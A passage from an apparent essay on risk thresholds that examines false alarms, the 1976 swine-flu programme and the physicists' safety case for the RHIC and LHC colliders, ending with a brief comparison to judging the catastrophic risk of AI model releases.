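Repeated false alarms don't by themselves make a low threshold wrong, because a policy that produces more of them also prevents more misses. But the cost of each alarm still has to be low enough. Nesse gives the example of the ban on parking next to fire hydrants. The chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000, so if the parking space is worth $20 a day, the ban pays only if a blocked hydrant would add more than $2 million to the damage from a fire. Nesse suspects it would not, and suggests that towns might be safer if they installed parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

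The rule can also fail when each false alarm makes the next one more harmful. As R rises, a smaller share of alarms are real. In the panel's normal-score example, about 67% of restricted models are dangerous at R = 1, about 5% at R = 100, and about 1.1% at R = 10,000. The last figure is barely above the prior of 1%, so at that point a restriction is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. Developers might then move abroad, or governments might ignore the panel.

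To include this in the rule, let *a* be the share of all models that the panel restricts needlessly, and suppose that each false alarm costs 1 + *ka* instead of 1. The total cost of false alarms per model is then *a* + *ka*². One more false alarm adds 1 + 2*ka*, because it also raises the cost of all the others. The panel should therefore use R/(1 + 2*ka*) as its cost ratio. The table shows the result for R = 10,000.

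| Cost of each false alarm if the panel restricts every model | Effective cost ratio | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed cost) | 10,000 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 11 (*k* = 10) | 865 | 53% | 1.9% |
| 100 (*k* = 100) | 195 | 25% | 9.0% |

The rising cost of a false alarm moves the cutoff back towards the middle of the two groups, so the panel accepts more misses. But that cost stops rising once the panel restricts everything, while R can keep growing, so a large enough R still leads the panel to restrict most harmless models. With *k* = 100 and R = 1,000,000, it would again restrict 85% of them.

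The threshold has a floor if false alarms reduce trust in later warnings (the cry-wolf effect). Suppose each false alarm lowers the probability that anyone acts on the next real warning by *d*, and one real danger will arrive before trust recovers. A false alarm then costs 1 + *d*R, because the lost trust can cause a later miss. The effective cost ratio is R/(1 + *d*R), which never exceeds 1/*d* however large R becomes.

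If *d* is 0.1%, the threshold can't fall below about 0.1%. For the panel's original two-result test, R* rises from 891 to about 8,200. If *d* is larger than 1 in 891, or about 0.11%, there is no R*, and the panel should release a model after a clean result at any value of R. If alarms do reduce trust, a small loss per alarm is therefore enough to prevent a blanket prohibition.

### Do people stop responding?

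Animals often respond less to a signal that repeatedly comes to nothing, a process Nesse describes as habituation. Sea slugs withdraw less after repeated touches, and dogs that have learned to easily escape a shock stay calm when they notice the signal for it. Therapists use the same process to treat phobias, but the exposures have to last from many minutes to hours.

False alarms can also have the opposite effect, with each one making the next response more likely, so that *d* is negative. Nesse notes that people who have a panic attack often react as if they had met a real danger, and become more cautious and more prone to further attacks. Whether people calm down seems to depend on recognising that the alarm was false.

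The 1976 vaccination figures don't show a clear loss of response either. In August, 53% of Americans told Gallup that they intended to get the vaccine. That share declined in polls after the Pittsburgh deaths, but weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million at the time of the deaths to 6.4 million a month later, before falling to 2.3 million by the second week of December. Neustadt and Fineberg attribute part of the fall to a shortage of children's doses and the indifference of private doctors, and there was also no epidemic.

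The publisher's summary of Neustadt and Fineberg's book refers to a "progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". In the book, Neustadt and Fineberg found most of the damage among doctors, journalists, politicians and the officials involved, many of whom remembered the programme as a fiasco. Califano replaced Sencer, partly because the affair had weakened him. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and possibly positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but they added that nobody had good information on this.

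An effect on trust could take years to appear. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, two public-health specialists, Larson and Heymann, argued in writing about the 2009 pandemic that earlier vaccine scares influence how people respond to later warnings. They did not estimate how much trust is lost.

The federal government continued to support flu vaccination after 1976. When a new strain reached the United States from the Soviet Union in January 1978, Califano's advisers recommended federal funding for about 30 million doses, this time only for people at high risk.

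## How did physicists argue that the Large Hadron Collider was safe?

Physicists who asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth had no sign of danger like the dead recruit and the virus that swine flu officials could examine. They had only theories in which a disaster was conceivable. A miss would have killed everyone, so R was enormous and the threshold extremely low. The physicists argued, without working out a threshold, that the laws of physics ruled the disasters out and that the same kinds of collisions had already happened many times in nature without harm.

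A collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and collides them so that physicists can study the debris. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) does this in a ring 26.7 kilometres around, under the border between France and Switzerland. It belongs to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. The safety debate began in 1999 with a less powerful machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island built to collide gold nuclei.

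### The feared disasters

Most of the worry about RHIC concerned strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain heavier strange quarks. Some physicists think strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, would be harmless if it had a positive charge, because electrons would surround it as they surround any nucleus. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that it might eventually turn the Earth into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

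Physicists considered whether a collision could create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and absorb it. They also considered vacuum decay, which would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower-energy state that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Dar and his co-authors suspected that the alarm started in *Scientific American* in July 1999. Replying to a letter from Walter Wagner, the physicist Frank Wilczek compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the scenarios.

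*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, quickly dismissed black holes because, even on very generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would have only about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one.

They argued that strangelets could cause a disaster only if strange matter was stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to reach ordinary matter, the stable form had a negative charge, and a collision produced one. They thought each condition unlikely, especially the last, because strangelets are cold and fragile while the collisions are extremely hot, and they cited a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. One model, which they considered a generous overestimate, predicted one dangerous strangelet of a typical size in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of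 producing one in that time would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

That figure is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Both groups therefore looked for evidence in nature.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles from space, mostly protons and heavier nuclei, and some have far more energy than any accelerator can provide. If a collision at the LHC's energy could destroy a planet, cosmic rays should have destroyed the Earth long ago. CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), quantifies this argument.

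Physicists first compared the energy of the LHC's collisions with that of cosmic-ray collisions. CERN designed the LHC to collide protons head-on with a combined energy of 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV). When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into the forward motion of the debris, so it needs about 100,000 TeV to cause an equally violent collision. Instruments have recorded cosmic rays with a thousand times that energy.

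Physicists then compared the number of collisions in nature with the number planned at the LHC. About 250,000 cosmic rays with energies of at least 100,000 TeV strike the Earth every second, which adds up to more than 3 × 10²² in 4.5 billion years. Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's entire programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so the equivalent has happened there about a billion times, and about 10³¹ times across all the stars in the visible universe.

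When n trials produce no failures, a rule of thumb puts the chance of failure in each trial below about 3/n. By this rule, the Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions puts the chance that the LHC's whole programme destroys the planet below about 1 in 33,000, and the Sun's survival lowers that limit to about 1 in 330 million. Both limits assume that cosmic-ray collisions are equivalent to the LHC's in every way that matters.

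Piet Hut and Martin Rees used the same reasoning for vacuum decay in 1983. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe from which a bubble would already have reached us. On that basis, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or below 2 × 10⁻²⁶ if they counted only nuclei as heavy as gold.

The argument was harder to make for strangelets, because making one probably takes a collision between heavy nuclei, and cosmic rays that hit the Earth mostly meet the light nuclei in its atmosphere. Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon instead, which has no atmosphere and has iron in its soil. They had to decide which collisions on the Moon were similar enough to RHIC's, and the table shows how much the limits depend on that choice. The limits already allow for the many strangelets that would break up before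 they came to rest.

| Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Limit on the chance of a dangerous strangelet in RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit) |

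Jaffe and colleagues preferred the limit in the top row because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough to stand in for gold. But this choice relies on theory again, and the limit gets weaker as the collisions more closely match RHIC's.

### Fast and slow debris

Cosmic-ray collisions also produce faster debris than collider collisions. In a collider, two equal beams meet head-on, so some of the debris can be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris moves at nearly the speed of light. A slow strangelet could come to rest intact in a magnet or a concrete wall, while a fast one would almost certainly break apart. In the worst case, collisions produce strangelets only nearly at rest relative to the centre of mass of the two nuclei. Any strangelet formed this way on the Moon would have been moving at nearly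 the speed of light and would not have survived, so the Moon's continued existence would not be evidence that a collider is safe.

Dar and colleagues responded that slow debris is also produced in space, when two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on. They cautiously counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead, at RHIC's energy or above. If *s* is the probability that one RHIC collision produces a slow, dangerous strangelet, these cosmic-ray collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × *s* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy over 10 billion years. A star like the Sun forms from gas that originally filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × *s* strangelets on average.

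A strangelet inside a star would consume it and release more energy than a supernova, the explosion of a dying star. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would notice if strangelets raised that rate by half. Astronomers have seen no such increase, so *s* must be below about 10⁻¹⁹. Even at that limit, RHIC would have to run for an average of 500 million years to produce one dangerous strangelet.

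This argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before the gas around them forms a star. Jaffe and colleagues thought such a lifetime highly contrived, but they conceded that worst-case assumptions leave "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that this was a retreat from the first version of their paper, which had claimed very large safety factors based on the Moon's survival. Jaffe and colleagues based their final assurance on the physics that makes dangerous strangelets so unlikely.

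The LHC also collides lead nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Cosmic rays of that energy are rarer, and Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin is about 53,000 times smaller than for RHIC. On their worst-case assumptions, the upper limit on the risk of a catastrophe is about 1 in 9,400 per year. They suggested improving the argument before applying it to the LHC.

Ellis and colleagues used a different argument, based on RHIC's results. The mix of particles from RHIC's collisions matched what a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees would emit, and strangelets would melt at such temperatures. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would have a lower density of the surplus protons and neutrons from which a strangelet could form. Strangelets should therefore be even less likely at the LHC than at RHIC.

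### Evidence that only survivors can see

Several of these limits rely on our survival as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that nobody lives to observe the destruction of their own planet. If vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, few planets would last, but anyone alive would still look back on an unbroken history. On this reasoning, the Earth's survival has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

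Physicists can avoid this problem for strangelets and black holes by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets in the solar system still exist, and so do planets around other stars and many stars more than 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would reach us at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed.

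Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's date of formation. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this and estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once per 1.1 billion years on average.

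To turn this into a limit for accelerators, they used the RHIC review's estimate that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. The annual risk from accelerators is then at most about 1 in a trillion, and it could be zero.

The first version of the argument from Earth's formation date, published in *Nature*, contained an error. Kent showed in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the date can't be used to infer the risk of most disasters. A strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so a planet that formed early has no better chance of lasting until observers evolve than one that formed late. The revised version uses the date only for vacuum decay, which would also destroy regions where planets have yet to form.

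Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. He argued that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC review supports a factor of only 10, which would raise the ceiling to 1 in 10 billion per year.

### Three layers of protection against black holes

The RHIC reviewers had dismissed black holes because gravity between particles is so weak. But in some theories, space has extra dimensions too small for us to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at tiny distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might make black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the safety case changed in response. The 1999 assurances proved substantially mistaken, a 2003 CERN report relied on black holes evaporating, and a more complex argument followed in 2008.

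Giddings and Mangano (2008) made that argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They asked what would protect the Earth if each of the usual assurances failed in turn.

Physicists usually argue that microscopic black holes would decay almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate energy, and one from the LHC should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation directly, and Giddings and Mangano acknowledge that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that seem to be invalid. But later derivations that avoid those assumptions give the same result. Quantum theory also implies more generally that a heavy object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law applies to a black hole that forms from ordinary particles.

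If black holes did not decay, they should at least keep their electric charge. Quarks are charged, so most black holes that form from them would be too. A charged object loses energy at a well-understood rate as it passes through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (physicists give such masses in units of energy), and the Sun would stop ones far heavier than the LHC could make. Over billions of years, cosmic rays would have left many such black holes in the Earth and the Sun, and both still exist. A black hole might lose its charge by creating pairs of particles around it, but this process depends on quantum principles similar to those behind Hawking's radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one happens without the other.

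If black holes neither decayed nor kept their charge, only gravity would slow them down. A fast one from a cosmic ray would need roughly 3 million kilometres of rock to stop, so it would pass through the Earth. Most black holes from the LHC would escape too, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. In that case, the fact that the Earth and the Sun have survived cosmic rays would not show that the LHC was safe.

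For this case, Giddings and Mangano examined white dwarfs, which are dead stars with about the Sun's mass in a body the size of the Earth, and neutron stars, which are far denser. By the same rough estimate, a black hole would stop within about 1.5 kilometres in a white dwarf and a tenth of a millimetre in a neutron star. Even if all high-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which make the fewest black holes, a suitable white dwarf would accumulate more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

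Physicists then calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. Where they were uncertain, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. The result depends on the number of dimensions of space and time, of which we normally notice four.

| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (extreme case) | 300,000 years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
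| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

A black hole could consume the Earth before the Sun dies, in roughly 5 billion years, only if there were five or six dimensions. In those cases, black holes made by cosmic rays should destroy any white dwarf as massive as the Sun within a few thousand years. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Several that are at least 100 million years old are also massive enough to stop the black holes and have magnetic fields weak enough to let the cosmic rays in.

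This evidence avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, since we would have survived the destruction of a distant white dwarf. It also matters more than the other two layers, because a single mistake about quantum effects near black holes could undermine both. The white-dwarf calculation depends mainly on how matter behaves well outside the black hole, where physicists have tested the theory thoroughly.

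Shortly before the LHC was due to start, another physicist, Rainer Plaga, published objections to the argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Giddings and Mangano answered only some of them.

### CERN's conclusion and its reviewers

Ellis and colleagues relied on this study when they updated the 2003 report for CERN's management. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC", but gave no probability of a disaster. Jaffe and colleagues had given some probabilities for RHIC, but had declined to say how small a risk would be acceptable or to weigh the risk against the severity of the disaster. Kent, the judge Richard Posner, and Toby Ord and colleagues have criticised this omission in different ways.

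The reviewers had close ties to the work they reviewed. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 group worked in its theory division, and one of them was Mangano, whose own study supplied the main evidence on stable black holes. De Rújula and Heinz also worked at CERN when they defended RHIC. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, made up of outside scientists, endorsed the 2008 report. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a study of the legal issues, remarks that every possible expert witness had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in their own survival. These ties do not make the calculations wrong, and anyone with the expertise can check them, but few such people are unconnected to CERN.

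### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, whose letter had prompted Wilczek's remark about ice-9, and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy and others in federal court in Hawaii. They argued that the government had helped build the LHC without the environmental review that US law requires. The court dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because it considered the American share of the project too small for the law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

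CERN has immunity from legal process in France and Switzerland, so opponents in Europe asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the LHC, arguing that it threatened the right to life. The court refused in August 2008. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in 2010 because the complainant had not explained coherently how the disaster would happen. Johnson wrote in 2009 that no lawsuit had reached a ruling on the merits and that none seemed likely to.

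### What the LHC's operation has shown

Protons first circulated in the LHC on 10 September 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault damaged its magnets, delaying the first collisions until November 2009. The collision energy reached 7 TeV in 2010, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022.

The LHC's results have strengthened parts of the safety argument. Experimenters have searched for microscopic black holes and found none, which is evidence against the theories in which the LHC could produce them. Ellis and colleagues proposed testing the furnace model on the first thousand lead collisions, and the model has since fitted the LHC's lead collisions well.

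The LHC's own record of running without a disaster adds little evidence that it is safe, because cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and the LHC has added only a few more years of collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection also applies to this record, since nobody would be here to observe a disaster that had killed everyone quickly.

In the worst cases that Giddings and Mangano considered, a stable black hole would take at least tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. If the LHC had trapped one inside the planet in 2010, we probably would not have noticed yet. The age of the white dwarfs is still the best evidence that this hasn't happened.

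## Would the colliders have passed an expected-loss test?

RHIC, the older of the two colliders, passes an expected-loss test under some of the physicists' limits on the risk and fails it under others. The result also depends on how large a loss human extinction is assumed to be. The safety reviewers did not run such a test. Jaffe and colleagues considered the disasters "firmly excluded" by established physics, so they saw no need to weigh the risk against the loss. A physicist, a judge and three Oxford researchers did weigh them.

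### Expected deaths

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied each limit on the chance of disaster by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The main limit from Dar and his co-authors was 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit from Jaffe and colleagues, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Only their strongest, 2 in 100 billion, brings expected deaths below one.

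These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk equals that limit. Kent thought no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, provided society does not prefer gambles to certain losses and does not care less about each death as the number grows.

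Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but the threshold rule similarly multiplies the probability of danger by R. Dar and his co-authors had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their own limit allowed, a run of that length would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

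Kent then based an acceptable limit on British nuclear waste policy, which aimed to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million per year. That is equivalent to 5 in a million expected deaths per year. Dividing this by the world's 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for a disaster that kills everyone. Dar and his co-authors' main limit is about 2 million times higher.

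Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk further. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times as many as would die in the disaster, so the acceptable risk falls to 10⁻²² per year. Kent acknowledged that people disagree about whether to count these lives.

In July 2015 he corrected the paper, which had doubled the weakest limit from Jaffe and colleagues. The journal version had the same mistake. He added that all of their limits might be too low. They correspond to a risk at which the Moon would have encountered one dangerous strangelet on average, which would still leave it a 37% chance of surviving. Limits with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

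Some people at CERN and Brookhaven proposed a looser standard, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Dar and his co-authors' main limit on the risk is about twice what even that standard allows. Kent objected to the principle because an unavoidable natural risk doesn't usually justify imposing an avoidable one.

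A stronger objection is that Kent's limit ignores the benefits of the experiment. He partly agreed, since RHIC might lead to a discovery that saved many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But then the physicists would have had to argue that the benefits justified a risk, when they had instead argued that the risk was negligible.

### Posner's price for extinction

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, put RHIC's benefits at $250 million a year and its total cost at $1.7 billion, for a net gain of about $400 million over ten years. He put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which is $50,000 for each of 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, goes through these figures.

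At a probability of 1 in 10 million per year, the expected loss is $60 million a year. Over ten years, with later losses discounted at 3% a year, that comes to about $500 million, so RHIC would have a net value of minus $100 million and should not run. In the threshold rule, R is $600 trillion divided by $400 million, or 1.5 million. With the same discounting, the threshold probability of disaster over RHIC's lifetime is about 1 in 1.3 million.

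The table applies Posner's price to the physicists' limits as well.

| Probability used | Chance over ten years | Expected deaths | Cost of the risk | Net value of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, strongest limit | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 | $10,000 | +$400 million |
| Dar and co-authors, main limit | 2 in 100 million | 120 | $10 million | +$390 million |
| Posner, 1 in 10 million per decade | 1 in 10 million | 600 | $50 million | +$350 million |
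| Posner, 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 1 million | 6,000 | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Jaffe and colleagues, middle limit | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 | $1 billion | −$600 million |
| Jaffe and colleagues, weakest limit | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | $5.1 billion | −$4.7 billion |

Posner's own figure appears twice because reviewers reported it differently. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, gives it as a chance per decade, and at that rate RHIC passes the test easily. The $500 million in Parson's account follows only if the figure is annual. Either way, Posner chose a number between two upper limits on the risk, so it is not an estimate of the risk itself. The Harvard physicists Hemel consulted put the risk at effectively zero.

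The price put on a life is as uncertain as the probability of disaster. Economists estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and usually arrive at several million dollars for rich countries. Posner reduced this figure a hundredfold for risks below 1 in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such risks. Parson found his reasons unpersuasive, because people often exaggerate tiny risks that they dread or cannot control.

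With more usual values, extinction would cost 40 to 100 times as much. A risk at Dar and his co-authors' limit would then have an expected cost of $400 million to $1 billion, enough to cancel or exceed RHIC's net gain. If the benefits were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, RHIC would be barely worth running even with no risk. Parson concluded that people were unlikely to decide using such numbers and would more probably construct them afterwards to justify the decision.

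Posner's price is still far more permissive than Kent's standard. At the break-even probability, RHIC would cause about 4,700 expected deaths, while Kent would call a risk negligible only if it caused well under one.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

So far, these calculations assume that the physicists' arguments are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, dropped that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can estimate only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is:

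**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a serious flaw. If it is flawed, we put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 too. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe still happens is then about 1 in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

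Ord and his co-authors based their flaw rate on retractions of scientific papers. One study of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws should be higher, although physics may be more reliable than medicine.

An argument can be wrong because of an error in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Ord and his co-authors counted about 30 steps in the strangelet argument by Dar and his colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

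They then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the probability of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They generously assumed only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety case, so the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and his co-authors thought nobody could justify so low a figure without further argument. They called their numbers illustrative and concluded only that the existing safety report should not be the final safety assessment.

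Because of the formula's second term, P(X) cannot fall below P(X | not A) × P(not A), even if a report concludes that the catastrophe is impossible. The threshold, however, keeps falling as R rises. In the 1 in a billion example, the minimum risk is 1 in a million, so refusal has the lower expected loss whenever R is above a million, however low the report's own estimate. RHIC's R was already 1.5 million at Posner's price.

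When a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion, the true figure could be far higher but only slightly lower, so the main concern is that a flaw led the report to understate the risk. With a moderate estimate, a flaw could equally mean that the risk was overstated. Ord and his co-authors also allowed for a flaw in their own reasoning. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and we should believe the report, the estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. They denied that their argument forbids trivial acts such as dropping a pencil, which have no plausible way of causing a disaster.

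A second argument lowers the floor if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The gain is smaller if they share assumptions. For example, if one flaw in a hundred would undermine both arguments, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 100,000.

### How strong were the physicists' arguments?

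The best reply to Ord and his co-authors is that the LHC's safety case was much stronger than a typical scientific paper. They praised Giddings and Mangano's three-layered safety argument about black holes as an example to follow.

However, the first two layers (decay and electric charge) depend on similar quantum principles, so it is safer to count them as one. If that layer and the white-dwarf argument each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The LHC would then stay within the limit of 1,000 expected deaths as long as the probability of disaster if both fail is no more than 15%. A disaster would also require the LHC to make black holes and one of them to be trapped and grow quickly. A probability below 15% therefore seems easy to defend, and on these assumptions the LHC passes.

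It is harder to show that the LHC meets a stricter standard. To keep expected deaths below one, the probability of disaster if both layers fail must be under 0.015%. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year would require that probability to be about 1 in a billion, which nobody could establish by judgement alone.

The independence of the strangelet arguments is more doubtful. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), the physicist Francesco Calogero pointed out that theorists don't understand strangelets well, because they are clusters of hundreds of interacting quarks. He noted that a single unexpected feature might make them stable, negatively charged and easy to produce, in which case multiplying the small probabilities of these conditions would greatly understate the risk. He also thought it was a mistake to multiply probabilities based on theory by those based on cosmic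 rays. Kent agreed that the two lines of evidence are not independent, because physicists need theory to interpret the cosmic-ray evidence.

The collider papers also contained more errors than a 1 in 10,000 flaw rate would suggest. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their objection to relying on the Earth's survival. Their first correction contained an error, and Kent's critique contained one that stood for twelve years. None of these discoveries indicated that a disaster was likely, which suggests that P(X | not A) is small for colliders, even if P(not A) is not.

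*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Mangano gave a much lower figure in a talk at Oxford, putting the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the safety argument has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the overall probability can be that low only if the probability of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻³⁶. His figure can therefore only be the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right.

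Critics suggested ways to make flaws less likely. Calogero proposed having a blue team assess the risk objectively and a red team try to prove the experiment dangerous, and Ord and his co-authors endorsed the idea. Posner wanted Congress to consider a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival.

The physicist Joseph Kapusta defended Brookhaven's reviewers in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). He wrote that, to his knowledge, the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration, and that physicists enjoy finding fault with one another's work. He knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried about a disaster. He added that he did not believe the LHC would end the world, "but I cannot prove it".

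### What the collider case offers for AI

The collider reviewers had a specified mechanism for each disaster, natural experiments to compare with the collider experiments, and a very low prior probability of disaster. For AI, we have specified mechanisms for some dangers but almost no comparable natural experiments, and the prior is not very low.

The reviewers knew how a strangelet might destroy the Earth, so they could list the necessary conditions and examine each one. The panel could do the same for a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The model must contain useful information that the novice couldn't easily find elsewhere, it must output this information despite its safeguards, and the novice must then succeed in the laboratory. Testers can examine at least the first two conditions directly. Researchers can describe how loss of control might happen, but they have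 no established theory for calculating the probability of any step.

AI's closest equivalent to the cosmic-ray evidence is the record of earlier models. Even 500 releases without a disaster would only put the chance of disaster per release below 0.6%. That is a weak limit for a catastrophe, and it would not apply to a more capable model.

A safety argument that works for one accelerator may not work for a newer one. Kapusta describes a committee that met for a day and a half in 1978 to consider whether the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, could create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. The committee was reassured partly by the survival of the Moon. That comparison was fair for the Bevalac, which fired its beam at a stationary target, but much weaker for RHIC's head-on collisions.

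The biggest difference between AI and colliders is the prior probability of disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public debate, considers the objection that counting tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". These probabilities are expert judgements, and experts dispute them. The paper compares them to the judgements of engineers who had no large trials to rely on either when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*.

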